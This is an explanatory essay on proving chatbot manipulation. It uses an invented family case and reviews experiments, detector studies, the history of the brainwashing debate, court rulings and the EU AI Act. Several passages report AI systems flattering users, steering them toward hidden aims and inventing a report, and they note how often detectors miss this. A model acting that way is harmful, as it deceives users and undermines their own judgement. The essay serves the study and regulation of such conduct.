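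In DeepMind's summary of the research, King warns that behaviour in this controlled setting doesn't necessarily predict what happens in the real world. Even so, if Martin finds a dozen guilt trips in the transcripts, he has grounds to object to the means, but he hasn't shown that they changed Ruth.

### Predicting a change from the conversation

Perhaps software could judge the influence of a whole conversation better than Martin can by counting tactics. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested this with 1,035 people in Britain and the United States. Each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o. In some conversations, GPT-4o had a hidden aim, either harmful, such as promoting a product, or intended to help the user. Before and after the conversation, participants rated their agreement with a related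 statement from 0 to 100.

The researchers first tried four published methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. Nearly all the resulting scores had almost no correlation with how far people's beliefs moved. The best, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14. Shen and colleagues point out that these methods may still be good at finding manipulative language, which is what most of them were designed to do.

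The researchers then gave four AI models each conversation and the participant's first rating, and asked them to predict the second. The predicted changes had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 with the real ones. GPT-4o's predictions were one or two points too low on average, which the researchers took as a sign that it underestimates how much people's beliefs change. Gemini's and Llama's predictions were too high, by up to three points. Including a participant's background and personality didn't consistently improve the predictions.

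Despite these correlations, the errors for individuals were large. The real changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so guessing the average change for everybody, without reading the conversations, would typically have been wrong by about 22 points. GPT-4o was typically wrong by 20. If it predicted that Ruth's confidence in the water had fallen by 15 points, the real drop could easily have been 35 points or zero.

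The models were also given each person's first rating, and Martin doesn't have one for Ruth. Even a prediction that Ruth changed wouldn't show that the chatbot changed her, because the prediction could be based on doubts she expressed herself.

### How well software detects manipulation

To establish only that the chatbot used unfair means, Martin needs software that can recognise manipulation, but it doesn't have to predict belief change. Early systems were poor at recognising manipulation. Dartmouth describes a 2024 study in which researchers tested AI models on 4,000 film dialogues, and the models tended to misclassify rudeness and foul language as manipulation. Those cues are unlikely to help detect a chatbot that flatters someone, because it is usually very polite.

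Newer models do well on obvious cases. The AI judge in Akbulut and colleagues' study matched university experts' labels on 95% of clear examples. On a harder set with many borderline cases, it agreed with ordinary human raters only 57% of the time. The human ratings weren't a reliable standard either, since on a small sample of the hard cases, experts agreed with ordinary raters no more often than chance and with the AI only slightly more often. Ruth's transcripts probably contain many borderline cases, so Martin shouldn't treat a single verdict from a person or an AI as final.

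Good results on a test may not carry over to real users. *CogManip* (2026) covers 15 manipulation strategies in 1,000 scenarios, but an AI plays the user and another AI judges the conversation. The researchers acknowledge that a simulated user may not show the resistance or irrationality that a person would.

In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) tested a detector on live conversations between 150 people and a chatbot that sometimes tried to steer them. The participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation, and they could flag anything that seemed manipulative. Four out of five never flagged a manipulative reply. Participants flagged only 4% of the flattering or overly agreeable ones, yet these were the most effective, with people following the chatbot's recommendation 77% of the time.

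When the detector gave a simple warning at the moment of manipulation, people followed 54% of the steered recommendations, compared with 72% without any help. But they didn't flag significantly more replies. People seem to be able to resist manipulation without identifying it, and the paper cites other research in which people identified it and still went along. So although Ruth noticed the flattery, Martin can't infer from this that it failed.

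In the largest study of real conversations, Sharma and colleagues used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with it over one week in December 2025. They looked for three risks: that the AI could distort someone's beliefs about reality, replace their moral judgement with its own, or take over decisions that should reflect their values. In Ruth's case, the chatbot would pose the second risk if it declared Martin "controlling" after hearing only her side.

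A severe risk of distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%. Signs that someone had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of all conversations, and most of these people expressed no regret. Conversations with moderate or severe risks also received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual.

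These are percentages of conversations, so they don't show how many people the AI affected. Someone like Ruth, who talks to a chatbot every day, has many more chances to have a harmful conversation. The researchers also looked at each conversation separately, without knowing what the person believed beforehand or did afterward.

They found no cases in which the AI had actually distorted someone's value judgements. But their method could detect such a case only if the person recognised the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation. If Ruth's priorities shifted gradually and she was happy with the result, this method would have missed the change.

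### Why most flags can be wrong

A company might still want to screen its users automatically. In this invented example, it has 10,000 users and its chatbot has manipulated 2% of them. The software catches 80% of the people who were manipulated and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else:

| | Manipulated | Not manipulated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |
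| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

About one in four of the flags (160 of 650) are correct. As with the reliable change index, most positive results are wrong when the condition being tested for is rare. The software also misses 40 people who were manipulated.

If the chatbot had manipulated 30% of the people whose relatives complain, 87% of those the same software flagged would actually have been manipulated. But nobody knows the real percentage for people like Ruth, and Martin can't assume it is high just because he is worried about her.

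False alarms also accumulate when software checks every conversation separately. Suppose it wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless conversations, and its errors are independent. About one in six people who have 180 harmless conversations, roughly one a day for six months, will be flagged at least once. A company that counts anyone with a single flag as manipulated is therefore especially likely to misjudge its most frequent users.

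### Running the conversation again

Martin has only Ruth's transcripts to judge. With her permission, he can give the same model her messages again with one detail changed, which would be impossible with a human manipulator. In the changed version, she says she is leaning towards staying in her present job.

If the chatbot praises staying as warmly as it praised leaving, its praise probably had little to do with the merits of either choice. That would be good evidence of manipulation under Klenk's definition, by which an influence is manipulative if it wasn't chosen to show someone reasons. If the chatbot raises the same advantages and drawbacks whichever way she leans, Martin's case is weaker. He could run the same test on the conversations about water by having Ruth begin by saying she thinks the water is safe.

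He would have to repeat each test many times, because chatbots give different answers to the same message. He would also need to include anything the chatbot had stored about Ruth from earlier conversations, since that could have affected its replies. Even then, the tests would show only how the chatbot tends to treat someone in Ruth's position, and he would still need the evidence about timing and sources to connect this with her decision. He would also need the version she used, which may no longer be available by the time a family becomes suspicious. OpenAI, for example, began withdrawing its flattering update to GPT-4o after three days.

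## The dispute over brainwashing and coercive persuasion

Decades before concerns about chatbots, families made Martin's complaint about religious groups and explained what had happened as brainwashing. Many researchers preferred the term coercive persuasion for the theory that pressure, isolation and control of information can make a person adopt convictions they otherwise would not. Psychologists and sociologists argued about the theory for half a century without settling it. They rarely had a record of what the supposed victims had believed beforehand, or a comparable group of people who had not been exposed to the same influence.

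### Prisoners in Korea and China

The journalist Edward Hunter introduced the word "brainwashing" into English in 1950, translating a Chinese expression. In the Korean War, which began that year, some American prisoners cooperated with their Chinese captors and a few defected. Hunter claimed that hypnosis, drugs and conditioning could turn a captive into "a living puppet", as Anthony and Robbins (2004) recount in *Conversion and "Brainwashing" in New Religious Movements*. They are long-standing critics of the theory and describe Hunter as a CIA publicist as well as a journalist.

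Researchers who interviewed the prisoners afterwards found less dramatic effects. In 1953, the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton began interviewing American servicemen back from Korea, and found that their thinking soon returned to normal. He also interviewed 25 Americans and Europeans who had been in Chinese prisons, many of them priests, students or teachers, and 15 Chinese people who had fled after indoctrination at universities.

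Most of the Westerners had only done what their captors demanded. They had to confess to crimes to survive, but they didn't become communists. According to Anthony and Robbins, very few changed their convictions much. The main examples were a missionary's daughter whom Lifton called Miss Darrow and a Jesuit he called Father Simon, and even they changed only partly.

Lifton thought that the prisons used guilt and shame to undermine a prisoner's sense of who he was and make new beliefs more attractive. He listed eight features of such places, including milieu control, which is control over everything a person sees, hears and reads, and loading the language, which is replacing thought with stock phrases. He did not expect these to work on everyone, because he thought an extreme environment needed a person with extreme tendencies. Miss Darrow, for example, already felt guilty about being a bad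 daughter, and Father Simon had a habit of throwing himself completely into one cause after another.

This is plausible, but Lifton learned about his subjects' characters after they had changed. A psychiatrist who asks why a Jesuit came home sympathetic to communism will probably find an explanation in the man's past. Lifton's sample was also small, and he described only 11 of these 40 people in detail.

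The psychologist Edgar Schein studied returned prisoners of war and 15 American civilians who had been in Chinese prisons. He described a three-stage process in which the captors first "unfroze" a prisoner by undermining his self-image. They then offered him a new one, often through cellmates who had already accepted it, and finally "refroze" him by rewarding him for keeping it. As Anthony and Robbins point out, Schein made physical confinement part of his definition of coercive persuasion. He thought the prisoners stayed alert and rational throughout, and he judged the Chinese programme in Korea a relative failure given the resources spent on it.

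Schein saw similar persuasion in religious orders, college fraternities and the army, where people seldom object to it because they approve of the result. This comparison made it easier for later writers to apply his ideas to groups that did not physically confine their members.

In 1956 a US Army report called brainwashing a popular misconception and said that government agencies had failed to find "even one conclusively documented case" among American prisoners in Korea. This is strong evidence against the human puppets Hunter described, but weaker evidence that no prisoner's opinions changed, because documenting a change conclusively would have required knowing what he thought before his capture. A review of the evidence, published the same year, concluded that the prisoners who had embraced their captors' ideas were already somewhat sympathetic to them.

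### From prisons to new religions

In the 1970s, many young Americans joined unfamiliar religious groups, often of Asian origin. Melton's *Brainwashing and the Cults* describes how brainwashing became a popular explanation for why they joined. Parents could not understand why a student with good prospects would give up a career to sell flowers in the street for a Korean messiah. Some hired deprogrammers, who often kidnapped members and tried to make them give up the group's beliefs.

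In November 1978 more than 900 followers of the preacher Jim Jones died at Jonestown, their settlement in Guyana, most of them after drinking cyanide. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, reports that people were much more sympathetic to talk of brainwashing afterwards. She also cites a January 1979 survey in which Washington residents gave their opinions of several religious movements, including one the researchers had made up. One in ten claimed to have heard of the invented movement, and more than a quarter had an unfavourable opinion of it.

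The new groups rarely locked anyone up, and the psychologist Margaret Singer, who had studied prisoners from the Korean War, argued that they didn't have to. In *Attacks on Peripheral versus Central Elements of Self*, Ofshe and Singer (1986) discussed American cults, self-improvement courses and psychotherapy groups alongside the Chinese and Soviet programmes, paying particular attention to how central the attacked beliefs were to a person's identity. In this version of the theory, a group cuts a recruit off from friends and family, tires her out, controls what she learns and uses affection, guilt and group pressure to do what guards did in China. In *The process of brainwashing*, Singer writes that the usual outcome is "almost limitless control over the subjects for varying periods of time".

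Affection may well persuade people better than threats do, because prisoners tend to resent their guards. A flattering chatbot would have the same advantage. But Lifton's and Schein's research could not support Singer's stronger claim that gentler methods could produce almost limitless control. Their subjects could not leave, and most were still not converted, so evidence for her claim had to come from the new groups themselves.

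### Barker's workshop figures

The sociologist Eileen Barker collected the best-known evidence against the theory by studying the British branch of the Unification Church, often known as the Moonies. According to *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (Barker, 2011), a member asked whether she would like to do the research. She spent about two years negotiating her terms, which included independent funding and a complete membership list from which to choose interviewees at random. The interviews usually lasted eight hours or more, and she lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time. *Demographic profile of members and prospective joiners of the Unification Church* (Field) lists questionnaires from 224 members, 217 people who attended workshops and 1,621 who applied to attend.

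Barker also followed more than 1,000 people who attended residential workshops in the London area in 1979, where the church would have used any brainwashing technique it had. About 90% of them had no further involvement. Some 8% joined for more than a week, and fewer than 4% were still members two years later. Barker concluded that the church's techniques were "neither irresistible nor irreversible". An American study of 104 potential recruits had very similar results. The sociologist James Richardson made a related argument, pointing out that most such movements stayed small despite their supposedly powerful methods.

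Defenders of the theory replied that 4% was remarkably high. They said that only about 1% of the audience at the evangelist Billy Graham's rallies came forward to commit themselves to Christ, and those people went home to their families and jobs, whereas the Unification Church was asking people to give up their careers. They added that no responsible supporter of the theory had claimed mind control worked on everyone, any more than a doctor would claim a painkiller cures every headache.

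The Billy Graham comparison doesn't help much, because many people in his audiences were probably Christians already, while Barker's subjects had agreed to attend a residential workshop and were presumably more curious about new religions than most people. Measuring the effect of the workshop's pressure would have required sending 1,000 equally curious people to a lower-pressure event that taught the same doctrines.

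The formula for the probability of causation shows how much depends on this missing group. Suppose that 40 of Barker's 1,000 were members after two years. The table gives three invented results for the comparison group:

| Members after two years, out of 1,000 at the quieter event | Minimum share of the 40 members who joined and stayed because of the pressure |
|---|---|
| 2 | 95% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 36 | 10% |

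Barker's figures are compatible with all three. In the first case, the workshop's methods account for nearly every lasting convert, even though they failed with 96% of attendees. In the last, they may account for very few. A success rate, whether low or surprisingly high, is therefore not enough to determine whether the workshop changed a particular member or she would have joined anyway.

The figures do refute the claim that such techniques work on nearly everyone, and many parents were told something close to that. Deprogrammers charged some parents tens of thousands of dollars to reverse an influence that they said the children could not escape alone. Singer's phrase "almost limitless control" also fits badly with a workshop that most people left.

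Critics of the brainwashing theory also had evidence about who joins new religions. Anthony and Robbins describe an early 1970s survey of the San Francisco area in which the sociologist Robert Wuthnow scored people on their exposure to new religions, their liberal attitudes and their freedom from commitments such as marriage or a settled career. Among those who scored high on all three, seven in eight were attracted to Eastern religious groups and half had taken part in one. As few as 5% of people with very low scores were attracted. Stress and dissatisfaction made little difference on their own, although the theory's supporters often described recruits as people in a crisis.

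This suggests that recruits partly select themselves, which makes it even riskier to assume that a workshop persuaded everyone who joined. However, the survey asked people about their attitudes and involvement at the same time, and nobody had measured their views beforehand. Someone who had spent a year with a Zen group might have become more liberal there.

### Zablocki's theory of staying

Benjamin Zablocki, a sociologist at Rutgers University, thought his colleagues had dismissed the idea of brainwashing too quickly. He said they had effectively blacklisted it, since the two leading journals in the sociology of religion had never published an article supporting it. He also argued that too many former members had described brainwashing in careful interviews for it to be imaginary. That argument is weak, because a large number of interviews doesn't correct for bias in who was interviewed.

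His change to the theory itself was more useful. In the late 1990s he argued that brainwashing explains why members stay, not why they join. A person might enter a group for ordinary reasons, such as curiosity or a friend's invitation. The group then makes leaving feel so hard that she stays even when she has reasons to go. Zablocki called these barriers to leaving "exit costs". They might include losing all her friends, or a fear that she would be lost without the leader.

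Barker's 90% figure doesn't count against this version, because those people left before anyone could raise their exit costs. Her finding that about half of those who joined for more than a week had left within two years is more relevant. If the church was trying to trap its members, it often failed. But this result also needs a comparison, because perhaps far more people would have left an equally exhausting, badly paid job.

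Zablocki's critics replied that the theory has to be testable separately from the outcome it explains. If the only sign that a member faces high exit costs is that she hasn't left, exit costs can't explain why she stays. Anthony and Robbins cite Anthony's argument that ideas such as conditioning, regression to infancy and addiction can't be proved false when Zablocki and others apply them to religious groups. They say hypnosis has a similar problem because nobody can reliably tell whether someone is hypnotised.

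Some defenders of the theory tried to avoid circular reasoning by defining mind control by its conditions, such as isolating people or controlling their information, instead of its results. They argued that a group could practice mind control even if it failed to influence most people. These conditions can be checked, but finding them doesn't show that anyone's mind has changed. The effect on a particular member would still need separate evidence.

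Researchers could test Zablocki's idea more fairly by asking members how many friends they have outside the group, what they would lose by leaving and how satisfied they are, then checking a year later who had left. If dissatisfied members with high exit costs stayed much more often than equally dissatisfied members with low ones, exit costs would probably be part of the reason. If satisfaction alone predicted who stayed, that would be evidence against the theory. Even a positive result would not show that the group had created the exit costs deliberately, since a happily married person also has a lot to lose by leaving.

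The same distinction matters for Ruth. She may have started using the chatbot for an ordinary reason, her dispute at work, and had her first doubts about the water without its help. The chatbot could still have influenced her by making her reluctant to lose the only listener who always took her side. Martin would then learn more from asking what she thinks she would lose if she stopped using it than from asking why she started.

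Anthony and Zablocki argued at length without agreeing. In *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing Within the Discipline of Sociology*, Kent and Lindquist (2020) use this dispute to study how sociologists handle conflicting theories. They argue that sociology has no core of generally accepted theory, so political and ideological values can influence what researchers study and how they respond to rival views.

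### What the American Psychological Association decided

Both sides have claimed the support of the American Psychological Association (APA), the main professional body for American psychologists. In the mid-1980s its Board of Social and Ethical Responsibility for Psychology set up a task force, chaired by Singer, on "deceptive and indirect" persuasion. Singer, Goldstein and colleagues (1986) concluded in *Report of the Task Force on Deceptive and Indirect Techniques of Persuasion* that cults and some self-improvement courses had seriously harmed thousands of people and families.

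In places, the task force was more cautious than its opponents suggest. It described brainwashing as one end of a range of influence and accepted that a convert's own personality and actions play a significant part. It also proposed replacing the question "Are cultists brainwashed?" with how far a particular group's methods had harmed a particular person at a particular time. Martin needs to answer a similar question about Ruth.

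But the task force defined a cult as a group that, among other things, uses unethical manipulation to its members' actual or possible detriment. A group that didn't manipulate anyone would not count as a cult, so the research could hardly have found a cult that didn't. The evidence was also poor. Singer and colleagues wrote that all the studies of members and former members they had reviewed had serious flaws, including in how researchers chose their subjects. Yet a few pages later, they stated that a significant percentage of members were "clearly harmed".

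Thomas (1986), in *APA Memorandum on Brainwashing 1986*, told the task force that most board members "felt it was a good report" but wanted outside experts to review it because the issues were so important. Before the board reached a decision, the APA's directors joined a brief in a California court case arguing that scientists did not accept the theory as applied to new religions. They withdrew six weeks later. Fowler and Bigg (1989), in the APA's own account, explain that the directors withdrew for procedural reasons and never rejected the brief's content. The APA also told the court that its withdrawal did not endorse the opposite view.

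In a memorandum of 11 May 1987, the board told the task force that it was "unable to accept the report" (American Psychological Association, 1987). It found that the report lacked "the scientific rigor and evenhanded critical approach" required for the APA's approval. It asked task force members not to distribute the report without explaining that the board had found it unacceptable. The board added that it did not have "sufficient information available to guide us in taking a position on this issue".

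Two outside reviews accompanied the memorandum. Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi, of the University of Haifa, wrote that psychologists should not use the term "brainwashing" because it "does not explain anything". He also thought psychologists knew little about any technique of persuasion, honest or deceptive, and should admit it. Jeffrey Fisher, of the University of Connecticut, called the report biased and unscientific in tone. He noted that the task force had to make recommendations where "no good, hard data exist", and he wanted each supposed cult evaluated separately.

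Massimo Introvigne described the decision in much stronger terms. He is a leading figure in CESNUR, an Italian centre that studies new religions and opposes the brainwashing theory. Amitrani and Di Marzio (2000), in *"Mind Control" in New Religious Movements and the American Psychological Association*, quote him as writing in 1997 that the APA had officially declared such theories unscientific. Later that year he said on the radio that it had declared brainwashing nonexistent. They point out that neither statement mentions the board's refusal to take a position. Amitrani and Di Marzio also have a side in the dispute, since both led the Rome branch of a Catholic group that provides information about cults.

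In *Liar, Liar*, Introvigne reads that refusal more narrowly. He argues that the board left open only the general question of unethical persuasion, not whether new religions practise brainwashing. The task force's subject was broad and included psychotherapy and self-improvement courses, but cults were a central part of it, and the memorandum doesn't separate them from the rest. If the board had no position on the whole subject, the natural reading is that it had none on cults either.

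The memorandum doesn't help Singer's side, however. The board had asked supporters of the theory for their best case and found it inadequate. Fowler and Bigg add that the reviewers also thought the underlying studies lacked rigour, so the problem wasn't just bad writing. Zablocki's summary seems fair. In an email that Amitrani and Di Marzio quote, he wrote that the task force had gone too far by asking the APA to treat brainwashing in religious cults as a proven fact, and that the APA had declined to support either side.

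The APA's division for psychologists interested in religion reached a similar position in 1990, when its committee found no consensus that there was enough research to equate coercive persuasion with the methods that religious groups typically use. Several American courts later refused to hear Singer's expert testimony on brainwashing, but the argument has continued. In September 2026, Religion Watch's *Brainwashing's second act still targeting religion* described an article by Introvigne and Marco Respinti, who believe that the idea of brainwashing is returning through the interpretation of human-trafficking laws.

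### The same mistakes in a dispute about AI

A family that accuses a chatbot of manipulation can easily repeat the mistakes of the brainwashing dispute. The first mistake is to assess the person too late. Lifton met his subjects after their release, and the clinicians in Singer's task-force report mostly saw people after a family had become alarmed. Like Martin, they had no baseline and had to rely on memories that the dispute could have distorted.

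Researchers on both sides also studied people who were likely to agree with them. Barker notes that supporters of the brainwashing theory seldom studied current members and relied mainly on former ones, especially those who had been deprogrammed. Singer's task force complained that other researchers had used volunteers from groups that were trying to win over academics. Both criticisms were reasonable. Barker herself admitted in 1995 that social scientists had sometimes withheld unflattering information about the groups because they feared deprogrammers would use it to justify what they did.

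Studies of chatbots could go wrong in the same way. A support group for worried families will mostly attract people with bad experiences, while a company's survey of its regular users will miss everyone who was upset enough to leave. Interviewing more people from either group would not show how often chatbots cause harm. Researchers would need to sample randomly from everyone who had used the chatbot, including those who had stopped, much as Barker chose her interviewees from a complete list of members.

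The most tempting mistake is to treat every denial of manipulation as confirmation of it. Singer's task force accepted that many cult members seemed unharmed or even better off, but it cited scholars who thought that most of these people were "disturbed in subtle ways". If we count distressed members as evidence that a group is harmful and contented members as evidence that the harm is well hidden, no member could be evidence against the theory. Martin makes this mistake if he takes Ruth's statement that she learned something as proof of how thoroughly the chatbot deceived her.

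Ruth would probably deny that the chatbot had manipulated her whether or not it had, so her denial is very weak evidence either way. He should decide in advance what other evidence would persuade him that he is wrong.

A company can make the mistake of blaming every bad outcome on the user's character. Lifton could point to Father Simon's all-or-nothing temperament to explain his conversion, and a company could similarly say that anyone who became dependent on its chatbot must have been unusually lonely. That might be true of a particular user, but the company would need evidence of her loneliness from before she used the chatbot, and it would still have to ask whether the chatbot made things worse. Lifton thought that both the person and the environment were necessary.

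A chatbot also lacks most of the powers that Chinese prisons had over their inmates. It can't lock Ruth in, deprive her of food or stop her from reading something else. Milieu control therefore describes her situation poorly, unless she now asks the chatbot about nearly everything and distrusts other sources. Calling what happened to her "brainwashing" would imply more control than anyone has shown, and would make it harder to discuss the weaker influence that the experiments did find.

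The evidence about AI can be much better because a chatbot's conversations can leave a complete written record, if the user or the company keeps it. Barker had to live in the church's centres to learn what members said to recruits, and former members had to rely on their memories. Martin can check whether the chatbot praised Ruth's plan before or after she said she wanted to leave, which nobody could have established about a weekend workshop in 1979. The record still won't show what she was thinking, or what she read and heard elsewhere.

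Companies can also randomly assign users to different versions of a chatbot, which would supply the comparison group that Barker's figures lack. It would be wrong to give people a version for six months if the company expected it to harm them. But OpenAI could have measured at least the short-term effects of its flattering update by asking the small group who tried it about their beliefs and priorities before and after the trial, and asking the same questions of a randomly chosen group who kept the old version.

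## What courts and regulators accept as proof

Courts have had to rule on accusations like Martin's without a comparison group and usually without a baseline. Most have asked whether someone used deception or unfair pressure and whether it did harm, which is a narrower question than his. Expert witnesses have had less success trying to prove that a group had taken over someone's mind.

### The experts in the Fishman case

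In 1988, American prosecutors charged Steven Fishman with eleven counts of mail fraud, alleging that he had fraudulently obtained money from the settlements of shareholder lawsuits. He planned to plead insanity, partly on the grounds that the Church of Scientology had brainwashed him. Margaret Singer and the social psychologist Richard Ofshe were ready to testify for him. The federal court's opinion, *United States v. Fishman* (1990), summarises their proposed testimony.

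Singer had examined Fishman shortly after his indictment. She thought he had been eccentric and very suggestible before he met the church, and that its techniques had worked on these traits until he became delusional. Ofshe would have said that the church ran a long programme to make Fishman see the fraud as acceptable, and that his role was "little more than that of a clerk or a fall guy". Fishman said he had joined the church in 1979, but the prosecutors said he joined in 1986, after most of the alleged offences.

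The judge applied the Frye test, from a 1923 case, which admits scientific testimony only if the theory behind it is generally accepted in its field. Each side had submitted a similar number of statements from reputable psychologists and sociologists, so he gave more weight to the main professional association in each field. He found that neither had endorsed the theory that religious groups could overcome a person's will without physical force.

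He also doubted that anyone could measure such an effect. Most people hand over their money to a mugger with a knife, so everyone accepts that the knife overcomes an ordinary person's will. Some people give to a harmless beggar and others don't, and there is no agreed way to tell whether the beggar overcame a particular giver's will. Yet Singer and Ofshe claimed to know how much non-physical pressure would overcome the will of someone with a given personality.

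The judge excluded all of Ofshe's testimony, partly because he wasn't a mental health professional. Singer could describe her examination of Fishman and give her opinion of his mental state, but she could not base that opinion on her theory of thought reform. So the ruling didn't establish that Scientology had no influence on Fishman. The judge also wrote that the American Psychological Association rejected Singer's task-force report in October 1988, although the Association's memorandum is dated May 1987. The mistake doesn't affect the result, because the judge needed only to find a lack of consensus.

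In 1993, the US Supreme Court replaced the Frye test in federal courts, though some states still use it. Federal judges now treat general acceptance as one consideration among several, including whether anyone has tested the method and how often it is wrong. An expert who used software to estimate how much a chatbot had changed Ruth's mind would have trouble with the error rate, because errors for individuals were large in Shen and colleagues' experiment.

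### Suing over a lie

Two years before the Fishman ruling, two former members of the Unification Church had more success at the Supreme Court of California in *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn* (1988). In January 1979, church members invited David Molko, a 27-year-old law graduate, to dinner and told him, when he asked, that they had no religious connection. He went with them that night to a camp in the country and didn't learn that the church ran it until his twelfth day of group activities. He stayed, gave the church $6,000 and became a member. Tracy Leal, 19, had a similar experience and learned the truth after 22 days. Both left after deprogrammers hired by their parents abducted them, and both then sued the church.

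To prove fraud in California, Molko and Leal had to show five things: a false statement or concealment, knowledge that it was false, intent to make them rely on it, justified reliance and resulting damage. At this stage, the Unification Church contested only reliance, pointing out that both had known its identity before they formally joined. Molko and Leal replied that by then coercive persuasion had left them unable to decide freely.

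The justices ruled 6 to 1 that the claims could go to trial, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Church Can Be Sued on Recruiting*. They did not decide whether brainwashing exists. Because experts disagreed about that, they left a jury to decide whether it had happened to these two people. The alleged brainwashing was therefore still part of the case, but the plaintiffs could also point to a lie that anyone could check. The court could penalise the lie without judging the church's beliefs, which the US Constitution protects. Leal's claim of false imprisonment failed because it depended on the church's warnings that her family would be damned if she left.

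The dissenting judge thought the evidence showed that both recruits could still think for themselves. Molko had decided to go back to San Francisco before others talked him out of it, and he had threatened to hit a member who was following him. In the judge's view, the recruits' conversion had caused the damage, not the original lie. This is a reasonable objection, because a lie that brings someone to a camp doesn't explain everything she does there. But someone who can argue with her recruiters can still make a worse decision because they deceived her for twelve days.

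Ruth would struggle to prove fraud over the 1994 report that the chatbot invented. The report is false and she relied on it, but she would also need to prove that someone knew it was false and meant to deceive her. Her claim would be much stronger if the company had told users its advice was independent while secretly taking money from a water filter maker.

### Undue influence

Molko also wanted his $6,000 back on the grounds of undue influence, a much older idea that courts use to cancel gifts, contracts and wills. The Supreme Court of California cited a statute that defines undue influence partly as using someone's confidence, or authority over them, to gain an unfair advantage. The court let this claim go to trial too.

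A later California law, in force since 2014, lists four things for a court to consider: how vulnerable the person was, what authority or trust the influencer had, what tactics they used and how unfair the result was. An unfair result alone does not prove undue influence. Suppose an elderly man depends on a carer who keeps his family away, hurries him to a lawyer she has chosen and ends up owning his house. A court can infer undue influence from these facts without a test of his beliefs before and after.

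Courts sometimes shift the burden of proof to the person who benefited. In English contract law, if someone trusted another person and then made a deal with them that calls for an explanation, the trusted person has to show that the other acted freely. Evidence of independent advice often helps. For wills, English law leaves the burden on whoever alleges undue influence. California courts can shift it for wills too, if a person in a position of trust helped arrange the will and gained unduly from it.

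Ruth trusts her chatbot, and it may have flattered her for months, but her job application gives the company nothing that a court could order it to return. An expensive subscription would be different if the chatbot had urged her to buy it when she was distressed. Even then, it isn't clear that courts would treat a chatbot as someone Ruth trusted, because they developed the doctrine for relationships between people.

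### Laws against a pattern of control

Undue influence usually concerns a single transaction. Since 2015, England and Wales have also had an offence of controlling or coercive behaviour, which covers repeated conduct towards a partner, former partner or relative. Prosecutors must prove that the conduct had a serious effect on the victim and that the defendant knew or ought to have known it would. A serious effect means that the victim feared violence at least twice, or suffered serious alarm or distress that substantially disrupted their daily life.

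One objection is that the offence is vague, so police and juries may struggle to distinguish control from an unhappy relationship. Another is that requiring proof of a serious effect focuses the trial on the victim's reactions. Scotland's 2018 law avoids the second problem by requiring that a reasonable person would expect the behaviour to cause harm, whether or not it did.

The English offence doesn't cover chatbots, because they are neither people nor relatives. But Martin might be committing it if he repeatedly took Ruth's phone, read her messages and kept her from her friends to free her from the chatbot, and this caused her serious distress.

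France comes closer to making an altered mind part of a crime. A proposal in 2000 would have created an offence of "mental manipulation", but lawmakers dropped that wording after churches and human rights advisers objected. The 2001 law instead made it an offence to abuse the weakness of certain people, including anyone in a state of "psychological subjection", to lead them into a seriously harmful act or omission. The subjection must result from serious or repeated pressure, or from techniques likely to impair judgement. A 2024 law made it an offence to put or keep someone in that state if this seriously damages their health or leads them to do something seriously harmful.

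Critics regard subjection as brainwashing under another name and fear that courts will use it against unpopular religions. In 2002, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly invited France to reconsider the first law and clarify its terms. The requirement of serious harm limits the danger to these religions, but a court still has to decide whether a convert who gave away her savings was in subjection or simply believed. The court can't use the gift as the evidence for both the subjection and the harm, because that reasoning would be circular, like that of some theories of brainwashing.

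### The European Union's ban on manipulative AI

Suppose Ruth lives in an EU country. The law that most directly addresses Martin's complaint is Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which bans AI systems that use certain techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Under the European Commission's February 2025 *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, every element of the ban must be present, with a plausible causal link between them. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word, according to the Commission's announcement of them (2025).

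**Technique.** The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The Commission thinks "purposefully" doesn't require a human to have intended the manipulation, because a system can learn it from training data or human feedback. A chatbot whose training rewarded flattery could therefore qualify. But the guidelines exempt "merely incidental" manipulation if the company took suitable precautions, and Ruth's company would surely claim this exemption.

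Invented facts may likewise not count as deception under the guidelines if the company warned users about errors, built in safeguards, and did not intend or deploy the system for sensitive subjects such as health. The invented report on the pipes would be harder to excuse if the company promoted its chatbot as a source of health advice.

The technique must aim to materially distort behaviour or have that effect, so a changed belief or value isn't enough unless it affects what someone does. Ruth has stopped drinking tap water and applied for a job, both of which are behaviour.

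**Impaired decision.** The technique must also appreciably impair Ruth's ability to make an informed decision, and lead her to a decision she would not otherwise have made. Months of one-sided praise might do this, but an accurate list of the job's advantages would not. Regulators normally consider the effect on an average member of the affected group, but they can examine one person's case when the manipulation is highly personalised. The Commission says the effect need not have fully happened if the evidence shows it is likely. A regulator could therefore rely on tests of the chatbot and experiments with other users, without a baseline for Ruth.

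**Significant harm** can be physical, psychological or financial. Under the guidelines, its significance depends on how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible and how vulnerable the person is. One of their examples is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and puts them at risk of suicidal behaviour. Ruth's bottled water costs her a little money, and a better job in another city isn't obviously a harm. If her reliance on the chatbot had made her seriously ill, the case would be much stronger.

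So Martin's complaint would probably fail for lack of significant harm, even if he could prove everything else. The company could also cite Ruth's promotion, since harm caused by outside events it couldn't foresee doesn't count. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to a national authority. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the Commission gives the size of the fines as one reason to interpret the bans narrowly.

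### Enforcement and lawsuits by late 2026

The AI Act's ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025, but no authority appears to have announced a fine under it by early December 2026. Manipulation is still among the banned practices on the Commission's *AI Act* page, which now lists nine instead of eight after an amendment added AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.
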